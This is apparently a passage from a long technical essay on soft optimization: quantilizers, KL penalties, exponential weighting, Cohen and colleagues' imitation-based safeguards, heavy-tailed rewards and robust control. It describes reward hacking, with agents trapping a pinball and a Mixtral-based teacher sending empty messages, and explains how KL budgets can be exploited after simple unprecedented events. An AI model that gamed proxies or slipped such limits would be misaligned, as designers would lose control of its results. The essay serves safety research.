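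The limit of 1/q applies to a single choice. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes six decisions in a row and picks from the top tenth each time. A particular sequence of six actions can then be a million times as likely as under the base policy. If each action does separate harm, the expected total is still at most ten times the base policy's. But if a blackout requires the agent to loosen six safety limits, one in each decision, the blackout can be a million times as likely. Quantilizing over whole plans restores the limit of ten, though the agent must then compare complete plans. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games for this kind of reason.

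### When maximizing or imitating is better

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks when quantilizing gives the best guarantee. He treats the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part that nobody wrote down. He assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k under the base policy, on the grounds that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will at least demonstrate it. Which strategy can promise the most then depends on how far the proxy can be wrong in each direction:

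| Limits on the hidden part | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0, no lower limit | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's mean score − k/q |
| Never below −c, no upper limit | Maximizing or imitating | Highest score − c, or base policy's mean score − k |
| No limit either way | Imitating | Base policy's mean score − k |

The thousand plans belong in the top row, with k = 0.02. The proxy leaves out a harm and no benefits.

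Under the limit on losses in the middle row, a quantilizer can do worse than a maximizer, because hidden benefits can mask hidden losses. Suppose every plan in the top tenth has a hidden loss of c, and the lower plans have hidden benefits large enough to make up for it. The base policy then looks harmless on average, but a quantilizer keeps the plans with the losses and discards the ones with the benefits. It takes the full loss of c without getting the highest score, so maximizing is better. If c is small, maximizing is the best strategy overall. With scores like those of the thousand plans and a largest possible loss of 0.3, maximizing guarantees 0.7, compared with 0.4805 for imitating the base policy. If the largest possible loss is 20, imitating is better.

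If there is no limit in either direction, the masked losses can be arbitrarily large, and every quantilizer with q below 1 loses its guarantee. This may be realistic for an agent with broad influence on the world, whose ordinary actions can have enormous good or bad effects. The guarantee is more plausible for a narrow task, where a proxy can easily miss a harm but is unlikely to miss a great benefit.

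Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that invites trouble:

- **Mountain Car:** a car has to reach a finish line on a hill. The proxy rewards it for being far to the right, and an agent trained on the proxy stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing.
- **Hopper:** a one-legged robot has to move forward. The proxy rewards it for leaning forward, and the trained agent leaned until it fell over.
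- **Video Pinball:** the proxy is the game's score. The trained agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely, a trick that the true reward penalizes.

The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring part of each task's human demonstrations, which numbered from 380 for Video Pinball to 3,835 for Hopper. They beat the proxy-maximizing agent on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better at Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applies. The experiments are therefore good evidence against maximizing these proxies, but only weak evidence that quantilizing is better than imitating. The quantilizers may have fallen short partly because each program learned only an approximation of the quantilizer from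 a limited number of demonstrations.

### Penalizing distance from the base policy

Developers of language models use a different kind of soft optimization. They train the model to maximize its average score minus a penalty of λ times its KL divergence from the base policy, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule is

P(a) = D(a) × exp(score(a) / λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, write R for any other policy. With natural logarithms, its average score minus its penalty equals

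λ × log Z − λ × KL(R ‖ P)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so R does best by being P.

With the thousand plans and λ = 0.1, this policy behaves much like the quantilizer. Its mean score is about 0.90 and it picks plan 1000 about one time in a hundred, for a total of about 0.70. But it has no fixed limit like 1/q on how much more likely an action can become. The increase depends on the action's score, so an error in the score can make a bad action almost certain. If the proxy mistakenly gives plan 1000 a score of 2 instead of 1, the KL-regularized policy picks it more than 99% of the time. The quantilizer still picks it 1% of the time, because the plan was already at the top of the ranking. Under KL regularization, the penalty for always taking a plan that the base policy takes one time in a thousand is 0.1 × ln 1000, or about 0.69, which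 is less than the resulting increase in mean score.

If the designers know that every score lies in a certain range, they can work out a limit from λ. Without a known range there is no such limit, which matters most when the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous. Another common approach is to add the score to a measure of how typical each action is and choose the action with the highest sum. Carey shows that this can be even less safe. When the agent chooses from a continuous range of actions, the base policy gives any single action a probability of zero, so the action the agent picks could have an unlimited hidden loss. The KL-regularized policy at least spreads its choices. It also has a worst-case interpretation, which belongs with the fifth answer.

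### Repeated choices with no true hypothesis

The best argument for softness without realizability comes from *online learning*, the study of agents that choose repeatedly and see the results. An agent's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the single action that would have been best throughout.

An obvious strategy is to take the action with the smallest total loss so far, which researchers call following the leader. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) gives a simple sequence that defeats it:

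| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from action A | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Loss from action B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

After round 1, B is ahead, so the agent takes B and loses 1. Now A is ahead by half a point, so the agent takes A and loses 1 again. Over 10,000 rounds it loses about 10,000, while always taking the same action would have lost about 5,000. This agent is like a Bayesian whose hypotheses all give each action a steady average loss. It maximizes correctly given that false assumption.

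*Exponential weighting*, also called Hedge, is the soft alternative. The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to

exp(−η × total loss so far)

where η is a learning rate. This is the same formula as the KL-regularized policy, with past losses in place of the proxy score and η in place of 1/λ. As η grows, the agent puts more and more of its probability on the leader, and in the limit it follows the leader every time. If losses lie between 0 and 1, and there are K actions and T rounds, the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) sets η to √(8 ln K / T). The expected regret is then at most

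√(T × ln K / 2)

For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 59, so on any sequence the agent's expected loss is at most about 59 more than the better action's. On the alternating sequence, either action loses about 5,000, so the agent's expected loss can be at most about 5,059. Its actual expected loss is about 5,029.

As *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) stresses, most results of this kind make no statistical assumption about the data, so they hold even if an opponent who knows the agent's method chooses the losses. Hard choice fails against such an opponent because it is predictable. If there are two actions, the opponent can give the one the agent will choose a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. After 10,000 rounds the agent has a total loss of 10,000, but always playing the better of the two actions would have given a loss of at most 5,000, since the two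 actions' losses add up to 10,000. *Online Learning* (2019) points out that such an opponent also defeats any strategy that estimates how the data arise and acts on the estimate, because the opponent can change the data as soon as the agent does so.

This theorem supports optimizing less hard and doesn't need a true hypothesis, but its result is modest. An agent that noticed the alternation could choose the right action every time and lose almost nothing, so a better model would beat softer optimization by about 5,000. When the losses come from a steady source, the leader seldom changes, and following it often works better than more sophisticated methods.

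The guarantee also requires the agent to learn after each round what every action would have lost, including the ones it didn't take, and the agent needs many rounds to make use of this feedback. An agent that makes one irreversible choice gets the feedback too late to use it. For a single choice among a thousand plans, the limit on regret is √(ln 1000 / 2), or about 1.9 times the largest possible loss, so the guarantee provides no protection.

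The losses also have to be true losses. If the agent with the thousand plans saw only proxy scores after each round, exponential weighting would keep its regret low as measured by the proxy. Plan 1000 would score 0.001 higher than plan 999 in every round, so after enough rounds the agent would choose plan 1000 nearly every time.

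## What soft optimization does in unprecedented situations

A quantilizer does at most 1/q times as much harm as its base policy, so it is only as safe as that policy. A careful person would make a good base policy, but nobody can write down the probability that a person would take each action in each situation. Developers instead train a model to predict what people do and use it as the base policy. The model's predictions are least reliable in situations unlike any in its training data.

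Suppose a person picks at random from plans 1 to 999 and never picks plan 1000, which has a harm of 20. A program estimates her policy from 9,000 of her choices, adding one to the count of every plan so that none gets a probability of zero. It gives plan 1000 a probability of 1/10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that uses this model picks plan 1000 one time in a thousand, for an expected harm of 0.02. The person's expected harm is zero, but the quantilizer's guarantee only limits its expected harm to ten times that of the model, which is 0.002.

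An agent with only a limit on its KL divergence from the model can do worse. Always picking plan 1000 gives a KL divergence of log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. If the program is given 99,000 choices to learn from instead of 9,000, the divergence rises only to 16.6 bits.

### Two small divergences

Cohen and colleagues explained the appeal of a KL penalty in their 2024 paper and also showed how it can fail. Training makes the trusted person's divergence from the base model small, and the penalty keeps the agent's divergence from the base model small. Together, these don't guarantee that the agent's divergence from the trusted person is small, which is what designers want.

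It would follow for ordinary distances. If two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are within two miles of each other, by the triangle inequality. KL divergence does not obey that inequality, and the proof takes two lines. Let the trusted person never take a certain action, and let the base model and the agent both take it with probability p. Then

KL(trusted ‖ base) = log [1 / (1 − p)] and KL(agent ‖ base) = 0

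but KL(agent ‖ trusted) is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the person never does. If p is 0.01, the first divergence is only about 0.014 bits.

### After a simple event that has never happened before

The main theorem in the paper concerns a base model that is an ideal Bayesian imitator. It uses Solomonoff's prior over all computable policies and updates on a record of what trusted people did. Suppose an event E happens for the first time. For any level of expected reward v below the maximum, Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy exceeds v while its divergence from the imitator, over the whole rest of the agent's life, is at most about

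Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d bits

K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x, as before. U is the reward function, and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The program needs the product v × ξ to determine when to stop searching for a better policy. The constant d covers the code for the search. The bound doesn't depend on how carefully the trusted people behaved.

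To see why, take any program in the imitator's mixture, such as one that predicts people very well. A second program can copy it until E happens and then switch to a policy with near-maximal reward. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first one's. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data changes the ratio of their weights. The same is true of every program in the mixture. Therefore, when E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on the prediction that people will now maximize reward, and an agent that does so diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits.

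The imitator makes no reasoning error by following Cromwell's rule and ruling nothing out, because it has no data on what people do after E. The agent can exploit this by matching the imitator exactly, without penalty, until something simple and unprecedented happens.

How much this matters depends on the kind of soft optimization. Suppose Δ is 20, and the imitator gives the switch a probability of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. A KL limit of 20 bits lets the agent switch every time. A limit of 1 bit still lets it switch about one time in fifteen, because KL divergence is an average and the agent can behave normally the rest of the time. A quantilizer over whole plans with q = 0.5 also diverges from its base policy by 1 bit, but it can at most double the probability of any plan, so it switches no more than about two times in a million. The theorem is therefore a much more serious problem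 for KL limits than for quantilizers that keep a large fraction of the base policy.

More training data helps, because once an event has happened it is no longer unprecedented, and the simplest unprecedented events that remain are more complex. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your past month with the simplest one of your second month of life. But they prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity, including the logarithm of the amount of data and the logarithm of that logarithm.

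The proof uses the passage of time as a source of new events. Reaching step T is always new, and some enormous values of T, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions. No real agent will run for 10¹⁰⁰ steps, which limits what the result tells us about real agents. How often an agent meets a simple novelty within its lifetime is an empirical question. The paper's evidence comes from self-driving car developers, who have enormous datasets but still keep encountering road conditions that are not in them.

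The theorem also says only that a policy with near-maximal reward lies within the limit. Whether that policy is harmful depends on the proxy.

### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument using the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. The base version was trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive it sounded on a scale from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Mixtral also served as the base policy.

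They first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty on divergence at every token, but had trouble tuning it. When the penalty was low, the agent found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty stopped mattering. When it was high enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a budget into the agent's network, which capped the total divergence for the conversation at 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits). They trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

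The agents with 20 nats learned to send empty messages. When the teacher's message was empty, the student's reply was too. Each empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5, and many more empty replies than real ones fit into 256 tokens. The agents even removed the blank lines between messages to make room for more. They used many of their nats on the first few messages. After several empty messages, the base model was likely to continue the pattern, so sending more took almost no additional nats. The agents with 10 nats didn't have enough to do all of this, but they used nearly all of them moving towards it and partly succeeded.

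When the researchers doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, the agents with 10 nats were silent about as often as before, and those with 20 nats were silent more often. A limit that looks strict per token can therefore be loose, because switching to silence uses up budget only once.

GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. It preferred the 10-nat agent's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 82%.

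If the base model gives a behaviour a probability of one in 22,000, an agent that always adopts it diverges from the base model by 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agents had moved further from people than from the model of people, as the argument predicts, but they are guessing about the data rather than measuring it.

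The experiment is good evidence that a small budget is enough for a lasting switch to simple behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the theory, because the agents switched at the start instead of waiting for an unprecedented event. They also switched to silence, which is simple whatever the reward is, and the authors accept that they did not confirm that reward-maximizing policies are simple in general.

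### An imitator that asks for help

The paper's remedy is to change the base policy. It borrows an imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which holds back probability when its hypotheses disagree. The imitator works in three steps:

1. It ranks its hypotheses about the person by posterior probability, and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it.
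2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose α is 0.05 and three hypotheses survive the first step:

| | Posterior | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
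| Third hypothesis | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Bayesian average | | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Lowest probability | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The cautious imitator takes A 50% of the time, takes B 20% of the time and asks for help the other 30%. It gives C zero probability, so an agent that has to stay close to it can't take C at all, because the divergence would be infinite. An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives C a probability of 0.03, so an agent that stays close to that imitator can take C every time with a divergence of about 5 bits.

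If the person's true policy has prior weight w, and α is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the first step never drops the true policy. As long as that policy remains, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. The agent's divergence from the person is then no greater than its divergence from the imitator, which is what the designers wanted. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as going from "don't do anything I would never do" to "don't do anything I might never do".

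The price is human attention. The 2021 paper proves that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes forever, the expected total is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³

where A is the number of actions. Requests for help therefore become rarer, but they may never stop. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, and the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. The bound itself is very loose. With two actions, a prior weight of 1/1,000 on the truth and a 1% risk of losing it, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁹, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any agent will run.

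In practice, the imitator may ask for help much less often. In the toy example from Cohen and colleagues (2021), it learns to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients, using about half a million hypotheses about how the human agent chooses. It asked for help 487 times on average over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

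The guarantee depends on the true policy being among the hypotheses, as it was in that example. The 2021 paper calls this dependence one of the method's main weaknesses, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person. If the true policy is missing, the imitator can be wrong without asking. Suppose a person calls heads 70% of the time, and the imitator, like the agent that watched the coin, considers only 40% and 90%. It usually becomes so sure of 90% that it drops the other hypothesis. With only one hypothesis left, there can be no disagreement, so the imitator stops asking and calls heads 90% of the time.

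When a quantilizer's base policy is a learned model of a person, the quantilizer still needs a true hypothesis, but about the person rather than the world. That may be easier to get, because designers can collect more demonstrations. But there are no demonstrations of what people do in unprecedented situations.

Nobody yet knows how to build a good practical version of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues mention using several models and checking for disagreement, but they hesitate to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all make the same mistake.

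Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, take a different route to a similar guarantee. Their agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below. If it gives a probability p to receiving −L from now on, its expected value is at most

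1 − (L + 1) × p

so with L = 1,999, a chance of 1 in 1,000 is enough to make it hand over.

When a simple unprecedented event happens, the universal prior gives some weight to programs in which everything goes wrong from that moment. The KL-limited agent could exploit similar programs, but here they make the agent stop and defer to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's optimizing part is never the first to trigger a given simple event, so the agent never triggers it unless a mentor does. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time, while calling on mentors less and less often.

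Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the L required, so the protection covers only fairly simple events. The agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and it might build a successor that lacks the safeguard. No computer can run the agent exactly, and its guarantees again assume that the hypothesis space contains the truth, this time about the environment.

### Rewards with heavy tails

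The KL penalty would have a weakness even if the model of a careful person were perfect. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a very rare action becomes far more likely. If that action's proxy score is large enough, the agent's average score can become arbitrarily high. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this is possible.

The condition is that scores under the base policy have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very high scores become rare more slowly than any exponential. Formally,

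e^(s × x) × P(score > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every s > 0

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the tail is heavy, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average score above the target.

Suppose the base policy scores above x with probability 1/x³ for every x ≥ 1, so its average score is 1.5. It scores above a million once in 10¹⁸ tries, and those scores average 1.5 million. An agent that raises this frequency to 1 in 10,000, and otherwise copies the base policy, gains 150 in average score with a KL divergence of about 0.0045 bits. The agent would have to reach scores above a thousand one time in ten to get the same gain, which requires about 2.5 bits. A given gain therefore requires less KL divergence when the agent aims for more extreme scores. If the scores had an exponential tail with the same average, a gain of 150 would require at least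 138 bits.

The agent in this example behaves exactly like the base policy 99.99% of the time. If the enormous scores are errors in the proxy, and true rewards have a light tail, the agent's average true reward is almost the same as the base policy's. A designer who looked only at the proxy score and the KL divergence would think that a tiny change to the policy had greatly improved it.

Kwa and colleagues prove a related limit for quantilizers. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then raising the minimum score for actions eventually brings the average true reward back to the base policy's. The bound on harm still holds, but the agent takes on extra risk without improving the average true reward.

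When the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the average true reward grow without limit. This can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is right on average and has a light tail, but is much noisier for actions whose true reward lies between −1 and 1 than for other actions. Nearly all of the highest scores then belong to those mediocre actions, so selecting for higher scores never gets the true reward much above 1.

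*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly proves that the tail of the error helps determine whether too much optimization is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds that light-tailed errors can then be harmful too.

Real reward models have mostly looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones by scoring tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. Most of the score distributions were close to a bell curve, and one was ambiguous. A search for texts with unusually high scores found little to exploit. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Developers have still seen true quality fall under strong optimization,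 and Kwa and colleagues' best explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so well.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agreed that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test heavy tails, they raised a reward model's scores to powers of up to 10, which keeps their order but stretches the extremes. They trained a small language model on these scores and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Under a KL penalty, the proxy score generally kept rising, while the stand-in score rose and then collapsed. In a second experiment, a model learned to exploit a reward model's weaknesses directly. Heavy tails appeared without any stretching, and the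 stand-in score again rose and then fell. Light tails on ordinary text are therefore only limited reassurance, because optimization pushes a model toward unusual text.

Zhang and colleagues had better results with a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which for any order a above 1 is

D(P ‖ Q) = [1 / (a − 1)] × log Σ P(x)^a × Q(x)^(1 − a)

A Rényi divergence penalty penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily than a KL penalty does, even when they affect only rare actions. In the example with scores above a million, the same change produces a KL divergence of 0.0045 bits but an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 33 bits. In both experiments, the proxy score under the Rényi penalty typically rose and then levelled off. The paper also proves that limiting Rényi divergence sets an upper bound on the average proxy score for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions.

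But a Rényi penalty does not solve the problem of unprecedented events. After such an event, the policy in the 2024 theorem makes no course of action more than 2^Δ times as likely as the Bayesian imitator does, so its Rényi divergence of any order from the imitator is also at most Δ bits.

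## Fifth answer: planning for the worst near the model

An agent that accepts that its model is wrong can judge each action by how the action would turn out if the truth were an unfavourable distribution close to the model. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed this idea for macroeconomics in 2001, under the name *robust control*. Their agent does not enlarge its model, and it still takes the action with the highest score, but the score allows for errors in the model.

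### The multiplier rule

Let Q be the model's distribution over the results of an action, and u(x) the value of result x. An imaginary opponent may replace Q with any distribution P, at a price of λ for each unit of KL divergence. The value of the action is

V = min over P of [E_P(u) + λ × KL(P ‖ Q)]

A low λ means that the agent distrusts its model, because the opponent can then move far from Q cheaply.

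The opponent does best by making bad results more likely, in the proportions

P\*(x) = Q(x) × exp(−u(x) / λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With natural logarithms, any other P gives a total of λ × KL(P ‖ P\*) − λ × log Z, and the first term is zero only if P is P\*. Since Z is the model's average of exp(−u/λ), the value is

V = −λ × log E_Q[exp(−u / λ)]

Suppose a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.99 and −10 with probability 0.01. Its expected value is 0.89, so a maximizer prefers it to nothing. With λ = 2, its value is

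−2 × log (0.99 × e^(−0.5) + 0.01 × e^5) ≈ −1.47

and the agent refuses. The opponent has raised the chance of the bad result from 1% to 71%. With λ = 10 the value is about 0.80, so the agent accepts. As λ grows, V approaches the expected value. As λ shrinks to zero, V approaches −10, the worst result the model allows.

Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, point out that someone following this rule ranks options exactly as they would if they trusted the model completely but counted a loss L as exp(L/λ). So with a single model, we can't tell from people's choices whether they doubt the model or just dislike risk.

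### Harms that the model excludes

KL divergence is infinite if P gives positive probability to a case that Q gives zero probability. So the opponent can change how likely the agent's existing cases are, but can't add a new one, however low λ is.

In the example of the thousand plans, the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the true reward equals the score and that it is half the score. The worst the opponent can do is shift all the probability to the second hypothesis. Plan 1000 is then worth 0.5 and plan 999 is worth 0.4995, so the agent still chooses plan 1000 and gets −19.

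The rule is much more useful once the agent has thought of the harm. Suppose the agent believes that the reward equals the score, except for a one-in-a-million chance that plan 1000 causes a harm of 20. This chance lowers the plan's expected reward by only 0.00002, so an ordinary maximizer still chooses plan 1000. With λ = 2, the opponent raises the chance to about 2%, which lowers the plan's value to 0.956, and the agent chooses plan 999 instead.

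*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) applies the formula to uncertainty about the reward itself when language models are trained on human feedback. The formula could also be applied to the robot that had to choose between a dirt route worth −10 and a lava route equally likely to be worth 16 or −24. With λ = 10, the lava route is worth about −17, so the robot takes the dirt route without needing a separate rule about uncertain states.

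### Letting the evidence set the price

Someone has to choose λ. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, has the agent adjust it according to how well its models have predicted the data. The agent updates its probabilities over several simple models by Bayes' rule, applies the multiplier rule to each model separately, and averages the results. After t rounds, the price is

λ = c × t / LLR

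where c is a constant and LLR is a log-likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the data are under the best-fitting distribution of any kind than under the best of the agent's own models. If one of the models is right, LLR / t goes to zero, λ grows without limit, and the agent ends up maximizing expected utility. If every model is wrong, λ settles at a finite level.

In Lanzani's example, a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only a 40% or a 90% chance of heads. Each round it can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. A correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1. An ordinary Bayesian settles on 40%, the hypothesis nearer the truth, and bets on tails. It expects to win an average of 0.2 a round but loses an average of 0.2.

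The distance from the truth to the 40% hypothesis is about 0.081, so λ settles at c / 0.081. With c = 0.1, λ is about 1.23 and the agent values the bet on tails at −0.19, so it does not bet. The same is true for any c below 0.2.

Lanzani sets two long-run tests for an agent. First, it should earn on average about as much as it could guarantee itself whatever happens. Second, if its model is right or nearly right, it should do about as well as the best action. Ordinary Bayesians can fail the first test, as the coin example shows, and agents that always plan for the worst can fail the second. Lanzani proves that his rule can pass both, provided that one model fits best whatever the agent does. Rules that react to misfit on a larger or smaller scale fail in some problems. However, the right c differs from problem to problem. The proof also assumes that every result that can really occur has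 a positive probability in all of the agent's models, so the guarantee doesn't cover a harm that the models exclude.

Agents that are too lenient with their models end up in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, as a misspecified Bayesian would. Agents that are too demanding, perhaps because they expect even short runs of data to match the true odds, end up planning for the worst result their models don't exclude. An agent that follows Lanzani's rule may never settle. In his main application, a central bank doesn't realize that an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. While its policy is cautious, its model fits well, so its concern fades and it becomes aggressive. The model then fits badly, and the bank becomes cautious again.

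Doubt of this kind can correct a mistake that the agent never identifies. Lanzani describes a taxpayer who can earn 1 without effort, or 2 with effort that lowers her payoff by 0.4. The tax rate is a quarter on the lower income and a half on the higher one, so after tax and effort she would get 0.75 from working less and 0.6 from working more. But she believes that the rate is the same at every income. While she works more, she sees a rate of a half, so she expects only 0.5 from working less and keeps working more. Her model also includes random variation in the rate, which matters more at the higher income. With λ = 5, the multiplier rule subtracts 0.8 from the value of working more and 0.2 from the value of working less, so she cuts back. Once she sees the lower rate, she values working less at 0.55 and working more at 0.3, so she continues to work less.

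The same caution can make another mistake worse. A buyer who doesn't realize that sellers of better goods ask for more will bid too low. If the buyer also distrusts their own model of the sellers, they will bid even less, because only a bid of zero has a certain result. Planning for the worst reduces an agent's exposure to whatever it understands poorly, which helps only if it was too exposed before.

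Lanzani contrasts his agent with agents that switch to a new model when the old one fails a test. Those agents trust each model completely until they drop it, whereas his gradually becomes more or less cautious as evidence comes in.

### Doubting some parts of the model more than others

Andrews, Li and Shang consider a researcher who suspects that her model of the data is wrong and wants an estimate that will perform well even so. If she measures squared error and uses the multiplier rule alone, she treats every part of the model as equally doubtful. Her best choice in large samples is then still the maximum likelihood estimate, which she would have used if she had trusted the model.

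Her answer can change if she trusts some parts more than others. In an example from Andrews and colleagues, two teams run a medical or social trial, and she has more confidence in the first. She can fix some features of the first team's data and apply the multiplier rule to everything else. Fixing only the averages still doesn't change her answer. If she also fixes how much those averages vary, the best estimate starts from the pooled data and adjusts for how far the first team's results differ from it. The size of the adjustment depends on λ. In a simplified case, a single method designed to work reasonably well for every λ had up to about 50% more risk than the best method for that λ.

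Some other definitions of "near the model" do allow results that the model excludes. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. If we measure that distance in units of reward and let the opponent move the distribution by up to 0.05, the opponent can give any of the thousand plans a 1 in 400 chance of losing 20, even though the model gives this no probability. But like an evenly spread catch-all, this lowers every plan's value by 0.05 and leaves plan 1000 first. To change the choice, the designer has to let the opponent move the distribution further for plans that nobody has tried.

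*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this distance for the proxy rewards of language models. It calls the usual KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because the penalty limits how far a model can move but doesn't correct the proxy. It recommends correcting the proxy before optimizing it.

### The opponent behind a KL penalty

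A KL penalty is also a form of worst-case planning. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extend earlier proofs that the KL-regularized policy is the best reply to an opponent who alters the rewards. If D is the base policy and λ the strength of the penalty, the opponent may lower the reward of each action a by any amounts cut(a) that satisfy

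Σ D(a) × exp(cut(a) / λ) ≤ 1

A negative cut is an increase. Against a policy P, the opponent does most damage with

cut(a) = λ × log [P(a) / D(a)]

which lowers the reward of the actions that the agent has made more likely and raises the reward of the others. The average of these cuts under P is λ × KL(P ‖ D), exactly the penalty. The agent's score minus its penalty is therefore the least it can get from any altered reward the opponent is allowed to choose.

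With the thousand plans and λ = 0.1, the KL-regularized policy guarantees a reward of about 0.77. The opponent cuts plan 1000's reward from 1 to 0.77 and raises the lowest-reward plans to the same level, so the agent has no reason to prefer any plan. If the agent always took plan 1000, the opponent could cut its reward by 0.1 × log 1000 ≈ 0.69, leaving only 0.31.

The opponent is not allowed to introduce the hidden harm of 20. It can cut the reward of plan 1000 by at most 0.69, even if it raises every other reward without limit, and it can only cut one plan's reward by raising another's. The policy's actual result, about 0.70, is below the guaranteed 0.77. A quantilizer's bound does cover this harm.

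This duality shows that an agent can have a good reason to optimize softly even if its own probabilities favour a single action. But Brekelmans and colleagues also show that any policy that randomizes over all the actions is protected against some set of altered rewards, so the existence of such a set can't justify a policy by itself. A designer can use the duality to see which errors a given penalty guards against, and then judge whether the proxy is likely to have errors like those.

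### Hypotheses that leave something open

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. In *infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis can instead be a set of probability distributions, which can fix some probabilities and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might be that every second toss of a coin is fair, with no assumption about the other tosses. This can be true however complicated the other tosses are, so an agent can have a true hypothesis about a world that it could never describe in full.

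Each hypothesis is a set of distributions. The agent gives probabilities to its hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, but within each one it counts only the worst distribution. Suppose its hypothesis is that plans 1 to 990 have rewards equal to their scores and that the others could have any reward down to −100. Plan 990 is then the best choice, with a guaranteed reward of 0.99. Nobody has to think of the particular harm in plan 1000 for this to work, but the hypothesis does have to leave that plan's reward open. With the original two hypotheses, which both give plan 1000 a definite reward, the agent would still choose it.

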